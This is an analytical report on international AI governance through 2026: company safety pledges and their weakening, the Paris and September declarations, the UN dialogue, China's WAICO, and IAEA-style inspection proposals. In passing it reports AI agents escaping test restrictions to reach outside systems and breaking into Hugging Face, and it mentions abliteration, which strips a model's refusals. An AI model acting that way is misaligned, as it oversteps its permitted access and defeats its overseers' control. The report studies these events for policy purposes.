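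Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that, like Mistral, let anyone download their models, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it does not explain the missing framework, since Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and they have no exemption for downloadable models.

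Companies have a somewhat better record on an earlier and vaguer set of promises. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024. The companies scored 54% on average, with scores ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

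Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief copy it. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of those zeros may be misleading, because a company might have good reason to keep its security measures secret, and several signers hardly develop models at all. The companies had also mostly not promised to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues blame the design, because nobody had set up a way to monitor what companies did after signing.

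Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let government testers try their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Rewriting the frameworks

Companies can also meet a commitment by changing it. Zhu traced each commitment through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how strong it was. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

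Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn of each change. For 64% of material changes, the reader would not learn exactly what had changed, and for 30% they would find no hint of a change. Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. For example, one Google DeepMind threshold covered AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. Google DeepMind removed the number and the dates in the new version, and its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

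The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing an account of any revision, which is hard to reconcile with that condition.

These percentages depend on judgement. A Claude model did the first round of coding, other runs and other Claude models checked it, and Zhu was the only human coder. The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less well on whether a company had fully or only partly announced it, so the finding that most changes weakened the frameworks is more reliable than the 64% figure. Using Anthropic's models to help assess Anthropic's framework is also a slight conflict of interest, though the results were still critical of it.

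### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

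Anthropic's main argument for narrowing its safety pledge was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace (quoted in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also pointed to a lack of effective regulation.

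I would not dismiss the argument, someone at a rival laboratory might say, and they would be right: a lone pause may achieve little.

But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. Anthropic says the difference is that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. The fourth Seoul commitment, which Anthropic also signed, does not depend on what competitors do.

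Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix sets out commitments relating to competitors. The company had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any laboratory's promises. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

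The institute's reviewers accused the companies of weakening their commitments. One reviewer, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that companies had backed away from releasing new systems only with suitable safeguards and now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Another, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", but welcomed recent gestures by chief executives towards a coordinated pause or slowdown.

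Anthropic was open about the main change, and Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public explanation with revisions that other companies left unexplained. But the explanation was far from complete. Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, of which 56 were weakenings, removals or relocations and four were strengthenings. Anthropic's explanation did not mention or hint at 27 of the 86, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which is the largest.

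### The New Delhi commitments ask for less

At the New Delhi summit that same February, companies made a different set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures, and to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills.

These promises require much less than the Seoul commitments. They contain no risk thresholds and no duty to stop, so a company could keep both and still release a model that helps a novice make a weapon. The promise on languages has some value for safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. The data on use could help governments, though more with labour policy than with controlling AI.

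### Whether promises prepare the ground for law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary promises argue that companies can try out a practice first, so that legislators know it is feasible before requiring it. This is roughly what happened with safety frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines thresholds, and to comply with it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. Under the EU's code of practice, thresholds should also be measurable, and many of the voluntary ones are not.

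Critics reply that promises give governments an excuse to wait. At the time of the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". Wang and colleagues warn that a company can use a public promise to appear to take significant action while changing nothing. The Future of Life Institute says that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI send reassuring public messages that do not match their companies' stance on legislation.

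The promises did not prevent legislation, since California enacted its statute sixteen months after Seoul. Nobody can know whether it would have come sooner without them. They probably did influence the law's content. Legislators kept the frameworks' basic design, in which the developer writes its own thresholds, and added a duty to follow them. This makes the promises enforceable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones, because a precise promise is easier to break.

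SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework either. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its pause eight weeks later. In Zhu's sample, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them before the law took effect and 72% did afterwards, but there were too few revisions to tell whether the law made a difference.

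Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The EU's AI Office can compare the versions itself without such a rule, because companies that signed the EU code must send the office each update within five business days.

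## The two international declarations of autumn 2026

The New Delhi declaration left out the control of AI, but governments returned to the subject within seven months. In mid-2026, AI agents had got past their restrictions during tests and reached outside systems. The heads of several large AI companies had also said publicly that development had to slow down. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, said that OpenAI's Sam Altman fully supported Anthropic's Dario Amodei on this.

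On 21 September 2026, in the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration. The United States and China signed neither text. Neither text creates a legal duty, and the Paris Call is also partly a voluntary commitment by the companies that signed it.

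### The September call

The call has fewer than 300 words. The leaders who signed it mention AI systems that had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", and warnings from scientists and executives about the pace of development. They then state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that people must develop and use it in line with international law. They make three demands:

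1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
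3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

None of the three demands would directly slow AI development, even though the leaders cite its pace as a reason to act. Støre told NRK that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control. Stubb said the choice was between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and preferred cooperation.

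The demand for "mandatory" testing could be a call for new laws or only for stricter safety frameworks. A test is normally mandatory when an authority can penalise a company for skipping it. But the leaders addressed this demand to companies and wanted the testing in the companies' own protocols, which a company can rewrite, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause.

The leaders also promised nothing themselves. They "call for" action by governments and UN member states, as if these were other people.

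The website of the President of Finland lists 22 signers. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, incorrectly gives the number of countries as 22. The signers also include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Leaders of other countries can still sign, but the website shows no names beyond those NRK published on launch day.

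The day after the launch, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Without the United States and China, the signers have little direct authority over the companies they addressed. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only three are headquartered in a country whose leader signed the call: Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

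### Who signed in Paris

The official lists of signatories to the November declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society bodies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, an article for The Next Web, gives the same six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia) and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list.

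The Dutch list is probably the better guide, because the Canadian page says its list was still being updated. Japan's signature is in some doubt, however. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for closer cooperation at the meeting but had not signed. Ziegler may have relied on the earlier list, or a Dutch official may have copied the guest list, since the nine governments are exactly France and the eight others whose leaders took part, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026).

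If the Dutch list is right, every government at the meeting signed except the United States, which sent its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. So the drop from twenty countries in September to nine in November mostly reflects which governments Macron brought together. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both lists. Britain changed its position by signing, since it had refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025.

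Only five of the twenty companies that signed in Seoul are on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are among those missing. Hugging Face also signed the Dutch declaration, a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

### What the Paris signers promised

The declaration has three parts, on evaluation, accountability and incident reporting. Some of its wording is much stronger than the rest, so the table separates what the signers commit to from what they only recognise.

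| Subject | Who | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | all signers | commit |
| Publishing non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, with a public repository | all signers | agree |
| Complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | all signers | commit |
| Laws that clarify who answers for large-scale damage | governments | recognise the need |
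| Disclosing models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | developers | commit |
| Supporting evaluation by independent experts | developers | commit, but "where appropriate" |
| Means to shut models down | developers | commit, for operations "within their control" |
| The danger of people removing a model's safeguards | developers | acknowledge |
| Continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and protection for internal researchers | developers | recognise the importance |
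| A clear governance structure with independent oversight | developers | "committed to working on" it |
| Information sharing and early warning in general | all signers | commit |
| Sharing timely information on serious incidents | all signers | recognise the value |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | governments | commit |

The sentence on independent evaluation is the most heavily qualified. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that doesn't let outsiders test its models could argue that continuing to refuse is consistent with its existing practices.

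Earlier in the same part, all the signers commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, under independent evaluation and the oversight of national authorities. This wording is much firmer, but its effect depends on each country's rules. Where no national authority has set or recognised a standard, a developer has nothing to comply with. It is also unclear whether a state law such as California's SB 53 would count.

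The promise to have means of shutting models down is not qualified by "where appropriate". It also covers training and internal use, which matters because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. But a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The examples in brackets are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a company might claim that being able to restrict a model is enough. Developers promise only to have the mechanism, and the declaration has no rule on when they must use it and does not require anyone to test whether it works.

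Suppose a company that signed had an incident like OpenAI's, in which engineers noticed strange traffic long before they understood it. The company would have had no firm duty to monitor in real time, because the developers only "recognize the importance" of doing so. It would also have no firm duty to warn anybody once its engineers understood what was happening. The signers are "committed to" information sharing in general, but they only "recognize the value" of telling each other about serious cyber and AI control incidents.

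The governments' clearest promise is to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An outsider could check fairly easily whether a government offers such a channel.

### From September to November

The Paris declaration has no equivalent of the September sentence on human direction, oversight and control, and does not contain the word "human". It also omits the requirement to follow international law. But it is more specific about the dangers, mentioning cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "loss of control", a phrase the September leaders did not use.

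The Paris signers dropped the words "mandatory" and "pre-deployment" from the language on testing, along with the demand that evaluators get enough access to assess the risks. In return, nine companies signed, committing themselves in November to a weaker version of what leaders had asked of companies in September. The declaration is better in one respect, because it refers to the whole "model lifecycle". The summer's incidents happened during tests, so a rule that only required tests before release would not have prevented them.

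The value of this exchange depends largely on whether governments and companies finish the common framework. A finished framework would give legislators a shared evaluation method that they could later make compulsory, much as California did with safety frameworks. Without one, the companies will have given up very little.

The Paris text on incident reporting is more detailed than the September one but less firm. The September leaders called for shared reporting of serious incidents. The Paris signers only "recognize the value" of reporting, which they say could take place between companies and governments, among governments, and among companies, and could include warning signs as well as harm already done. The September leaders also demanded that every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The Paris signers recognize only that existing networks can make evaluation methods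 and results more accessible across regions.

The Paris declaration omits the international institution that the September leaders had wanted to "explore". Its closest equivalent is a passage on incident reporting, in which the signers see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The September leaders had also said what their institution should do, which included convening states when models cross capability thresholds. The Paris declaration omits this role too, as it contains no thresholds.

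The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives only one word to verification, another of the institution's tasks. In the Élysée's version and the Dutch version, the signers want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version, which may come from an earlier draft, omits verification. None of the three governments explains the difference.

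The signers list the September call among the efforts they are building on, together with the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting at Évian in June and a UN Security Council meeting on AI. They also cover two subjects that the call left out. Governments recognise that laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders, though part of their stated reason is to give AI companies legal certainty. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for editing a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but promise no particular remedy.

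### Critics and defenders

The French AI safety group CeSIA said the Paris declaration is weak, Stanciuc reports. It sets no shared risk limits, so each company can keep its own thresholds. It also sets no deadlines, so nobody will be able to tell whether the common evaluation framework is late, though outsiders could tell with the safety frameworks promised at Seoul.

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the September call and the other appeals at the UN that week but considered them insufficient. Aguirre, the institute's president, wanted every country to immediately license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and keep out of its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The capability that worried Aguirre most was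 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. On 28 September Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, responded directly to the call with a statement urging pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once.

These proposals would fill many of the gaps in both declarations. A licensing system sets out when a licence is needed, who checks compliance and what happens to a company that fails. But Norway cannot halt research in California. It can shut a company out of the Norwegian market, but Norway would then lose access to that company's models, and the company might be little affected. A large group of countries acting together would have more leverage. Aguirre also argued that the companies "have already lost control of their products", which goes further than the evidence from the OpenAI incident supports.

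When NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call like the September one changes, he did not claim that it would change much, according to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen. He answered that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they have, because a few companies in a few countries are doing the leading research. Støre argued that controlling the risk takes political action and clear expectations that technology companies will take responsibility. This is a reasonable defence of issuing the call but a weaker one of its wording, because the leaders could have promised to write mandatory testing into their own laws.

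Macron defended the Paris declaration by saying that participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. He wrote that France had obtained commitments from everyone on these priorities. This claim somewhat overstates the result, because the United States took part but did not sign, and the developers agreed to independent evaluation only where appropriate.

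A better argument for the declaration may be that governments can build on it. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China, which stayed out of both declarations, are G20 members, so Britain would have to persuade them.

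## The UN dialogue, China's new organisation and plans for an international agency

Unlike the G20, the UN includes nearly all of the world's governments. In August 2025 its General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which set up a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. Member states had committed to such a dialogue a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology.

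The UN dialogue's stated purpose is to discuss international cooperation and share best practices and lessons, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) wrote in August 2026 that the UN's work on AI could not lead to binding regulation, and that nobody there was discussing a treaty.

### Two days in Geneva

All 193 member states could attend the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and 163 sent delegations. More than 60 ministers came, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports. The session had four themes:

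- the opportunities and wider implications of AI;
- the AI divide between richer and poorer countries;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- human rights and human oversight of AI systems.

So human oversight, which the New Delhi declaration had left out, got at least half a theme.

In the six months before the session, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means developing the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored well.

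Governments may be just as worried as everyone else and still answer this way. Most of them have no frontier developer to regulate, so they can only ask other countries to make AI safer, but they could start a training programme next year. The South Centre (2026), which speaks for developing countries, told the Geneva session that AI governance needs financing and measurable progress. The people who write to a UN consultation are not a representative sample, so the ranking is only a rough guide to opinion outside governments.

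The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom. The session produced no negotiated agreement, and its main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE lists the recurring themes as AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation. The list does not include safety, which was the first choice of most groups outside government.

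Brookings held a meeting about two weeks later at which participants spoke anonymously. Several thought the UN session had gone fairly well, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract. Participants also found it odd that the scientific panel has a three-year mandate while the dialogue it is supposed to inform may meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The panel will outlast the dialogue unless the General Assembly extends the dialogue's mandate.

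The Security Council met on AI on 23 September 2026. Unlike the dialogue, the council can impose duties on every member state. But each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and one of them, the United States, had rejected international governance of AI the day before.

On 23 November the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A "framework" could be a treaty or another declaration. The timing is also awkward, because the dialogue's last authorised session comes six months before the deadline and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet it.

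### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, and Guterres attended the ceremony, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya, South Africa and Serbia. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

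This text is a treaty, unlike the declarations of the summits and of autumn 2026. It enters into force after only three ratifications. China ratified it first, in early November, and the Russian government accepted it later that month, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026), so at most one more country needs to ratify it.

Magliveras worries about this low number. The organisation's Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting, as long as two-thirds of the members are present. If all 38 founding members joined, at least 26 would have to be present, and 18 votes could pass a decision. With three members, two could meet and decide everything, and they might well be China and Russia.

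According to Magliveras's article-by-article account, WAICO has four purposes. Its members are to develop AI with a "human-centric approach" and make it available to all, widen international cooperation, narrow the AI divide, and address AI's risks together while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI, so it will not cover autonomous weapons.

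"Human-centric" is the closest these purposes come to human control, but a system can serve people's needs well without anyone being able to stop it. China used the stronger phrase that same week in the host's statement from the World AI Conference, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which calls on countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The statement also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and a way to trace what they did. These requirements are sensible, but a chair's statement is not binding.

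The treaty requires little of its members, who pay an annual contribution and can leave with a year's notice. Companies and individuals may also give WAICO money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, training, coordinating technical standards and supporting open-source work. Magliveras does not list inspection among them.

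President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That appeal has some force, because any state may apply to WAICO and the agreement sets no entry conditions, whereas the leaders' declaration at Seoul came from a small group. Magliveras thinks the organisation could matter more than its modest functions suggest. If it wrote binding rules, the UN could hardly ignore them, because the UN would have none of its own.

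Critics see WAICO as a Chinese bid for influence. It stands outside the UN system, and Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) links it to Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards. Speakers at the Brookings meeting said it was more about optics than clear commitments, and that it had no Western members and few African ones. The criticism about commitments is harder to answer than the one about African membership, which was a little unfair because Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa signed on the first day and Sudan and Togo two weeks later.

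The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. It aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, not to control what AI does. Ten partners, including the EU and Germany, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Participants at the Brookings meeting questioned what the group had to offer without a public plan, and said that many signatories mainly wanted assurance that Washington would not cut off their access to American models. They also feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would split AI governance into two camps. At least one country, Kazakhstan, has joined both.

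### Declare, inspect, report, refer

Neither the dialogue nor WAICO can verify what states and companies do, which was one of the tasks the September call proposed for an international institution. The usual model for such an institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

A state under IAEA inspection declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors visit and check the declaration by counting and weighing containers and taking samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind. They report to the agency, whose board decides whether the state has broken its agreement. The agency has no serious penalties of its own, so the board can refer a violation to the Security Council.

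The last step is the weakest. The board referred North Korea to the council in 1993. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a paper from the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, the agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI, as well as set safeguards and monitor compliance. Companies would notify their governments before each frontier training run and report on their largest data centres, and inspectors could later check these reports on site. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips, which would give states a reason to take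 part.

| Nuclear object | Closest equivalent in AI | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Serial numbers against a registry, signs of tampering | What a chip is computing |
| Enrichment plants and reactors | Large data centres | Number of chips, power use, usage reports | Work spread over many small sites |
| Enrichment to weapons grade | A frontier training run | Advance notices against usage reports | A capable model trained with little computation |
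| A finished weapon | A trained model | Results of safety tests | Copies held elsewhere |

The comparison appeals to Belfield because frontier AI needs equipment that is scarce, expensive and hard to hide. By Belfield's count, each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. Inspectors could concentrate on five to ten very large companies.

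### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Belfield's plan assumes that better models will keep needing much more computation. Belfield concedes that the case for such institutions would be much weaker if, for example, algorithms improved significantly. In 2024 Belfield thought that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations was possible by 2030, 10,000 times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with less than five times as much computation as GPT-4.

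This makes training runs easier to hide, though chips still matter because companies need huge data centres for experiments and for serving their users. A regulator could lower the threshold to catch hidden runs, but would then have to examine many harmless ones.

Inspectors can also learn less from chips than from uranium, whose enrichment a laboratory can measure from a small sample. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and says that all of them are answering customers' questions. An inspector can count the chips. The inspector could also send cryptographic puzzles to random chips, a method Belfield describes, and treat a late answer as a sign that the chip is busy with something undeclared. But this shows only whether a chip is in use. To find out that a tenth of the chips were training a new model, the inspector would need the company's own records or new hardware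 that reports on the work.

Theft would also be harder to detect with models than with plutonium, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Reactor fuel can be roughly distinguished from bomb material, but there is no clear line between civilian and dangerous models, since the same model can repair a company's network or break into it. Governments would have to agree on how much capability is too much, which they failed to do after the Seoul summit.

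### Whether to build one anyway

The best reason for an agency is that no company or country wants to be the only one to stop. Anthropic pointed to its rivals when it dropped its pause, and a government could use the same excuse about another country. That excuse would be much weaker if an agency let each side verify that the other had stopped. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence also accept the need for verification, and the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It states that the treaty's stability relies on it.

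An agency with two jobs might also suit both sides of the Geneva consultation, where governments wanted capacity and most other groups wanted safety. It could offer poorer countries computing power and training in return for accepting safeguards. WAICO offers the computing power and training without requiring the safeguards.

The best argument against an international AI agency is that it would mostly have to inspect the United States and China, and neither has much reason to let it in. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. The IAEA avoided this problem because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons, and the agency mostly inspects everyone else. That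 made it easier for rivals to support the system during the Cold War. An AI agency with the same exemption would cover at most a quarter of that computing power if only the United States stayed out, and about a tenth if China did too.

The United States has so far avoided compulsory checks even at home. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Belfield's plan was to build on an earlier American order that required companies to report large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The plan also relied on the AI summits to develop the safeguards, but the Paris and New Delhi summits turned to other subjects. Even if a referral reached the Security Council, the United States or China could veto any action against itself.

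For now, this objection seems to rule out a full inspectorate, but not smaller steps. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), based on 714 international policy documents, recommends cooperation in one domain at a time instead of a comprehensive agreement on principles. Participants at the Brookings meeting suggested that the United States and China might work together on responding to incidents with models that anyone can download, and on reporting risks that AI poses to the financial system. The Shanghai statement also called for global emergency-response mechanisms against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Such arrangements probably have a better chance than an inspectorate because governments would only have to tell each other what had happened, not let inspectors into data centres.

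## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is a framework convention, and its official title names human rights, democracy and the rule of law alongside AI. The treaty relies on reports instead of inspectors. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by late October 2026 it had one.

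Once in force, the convention would require states to bring their laws and practice into line with it. The duties cover any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. There is no compute or capability threshold, so an old program that ranks benefit claims can fall under the convention as easily as a frontier model. The drafters took the Bletchley Declaration into account, according to the explanatory report issued with the text (Council of Europe, 2024), but the convention does not mention loss of control. It is mainly about harms like the refused loans, and about threats to elections and courts.

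### What a state takes on

Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content. The explanatory report defines oversight broadly to include audits, ethical guidelines and education programmes, and only encourages states to include human oversight. Article 9 requires measures to ensure that someone is accountable for harm, which in practice means being able to trace a decision to a particular person or organisation.

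The rules on remedies are more exact. If a system can significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that someone documents how it works and how people use it, and gives this information to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to an authority. However, each state decides which effects are significant.

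Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, and the Council of Europe's commentary on it comes close to the strict definition of control by Rosenbacke and colleagues. The commentary says safeguards should include human review before or after a decision. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, and the reviewers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank clerk would have been much better off under these rules. But the commentary is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and the treaty never uses the words "human oversight".

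Under Article 16, states must have measures to assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life. These measures must take account of the severity and likelihood of harm, and include monitoring, written records and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each state also decides which uses of AI it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and must assess whether those uses need a ban or moratorium. The drafters recommend that any ban come with a review procedure so that the state can lift it later.

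Finally, Article 26 requires each state to have at least one body that checks compliance independently and has enough powers, expertise and money to do so. This might be an existing data protection authority, or a unit inside a government department, as long as it can work with some independence from the politicians and officials it supervises.

The phrase "adopt or maintain" occurs fourteen times in the convention. It means a state can meet a duty with measures it already has, and according to the explanatory report, guidance and other non-binding measures also count. A government satisfied with its current rules could therefore ratify the convention and change very little.

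### Companies, security and defence

A state must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and duties to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

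The other measures do not have to be laws. The Council of Europe says in its commentary that they can be voluntary, so a government could arguably cite promises like the ones companies made at Seoul. The government would still have to report to the other parties on what it had done.

Three signatories have made declarations about companies so far, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the convention's duties to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, which has more detailed rules. Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures instead.

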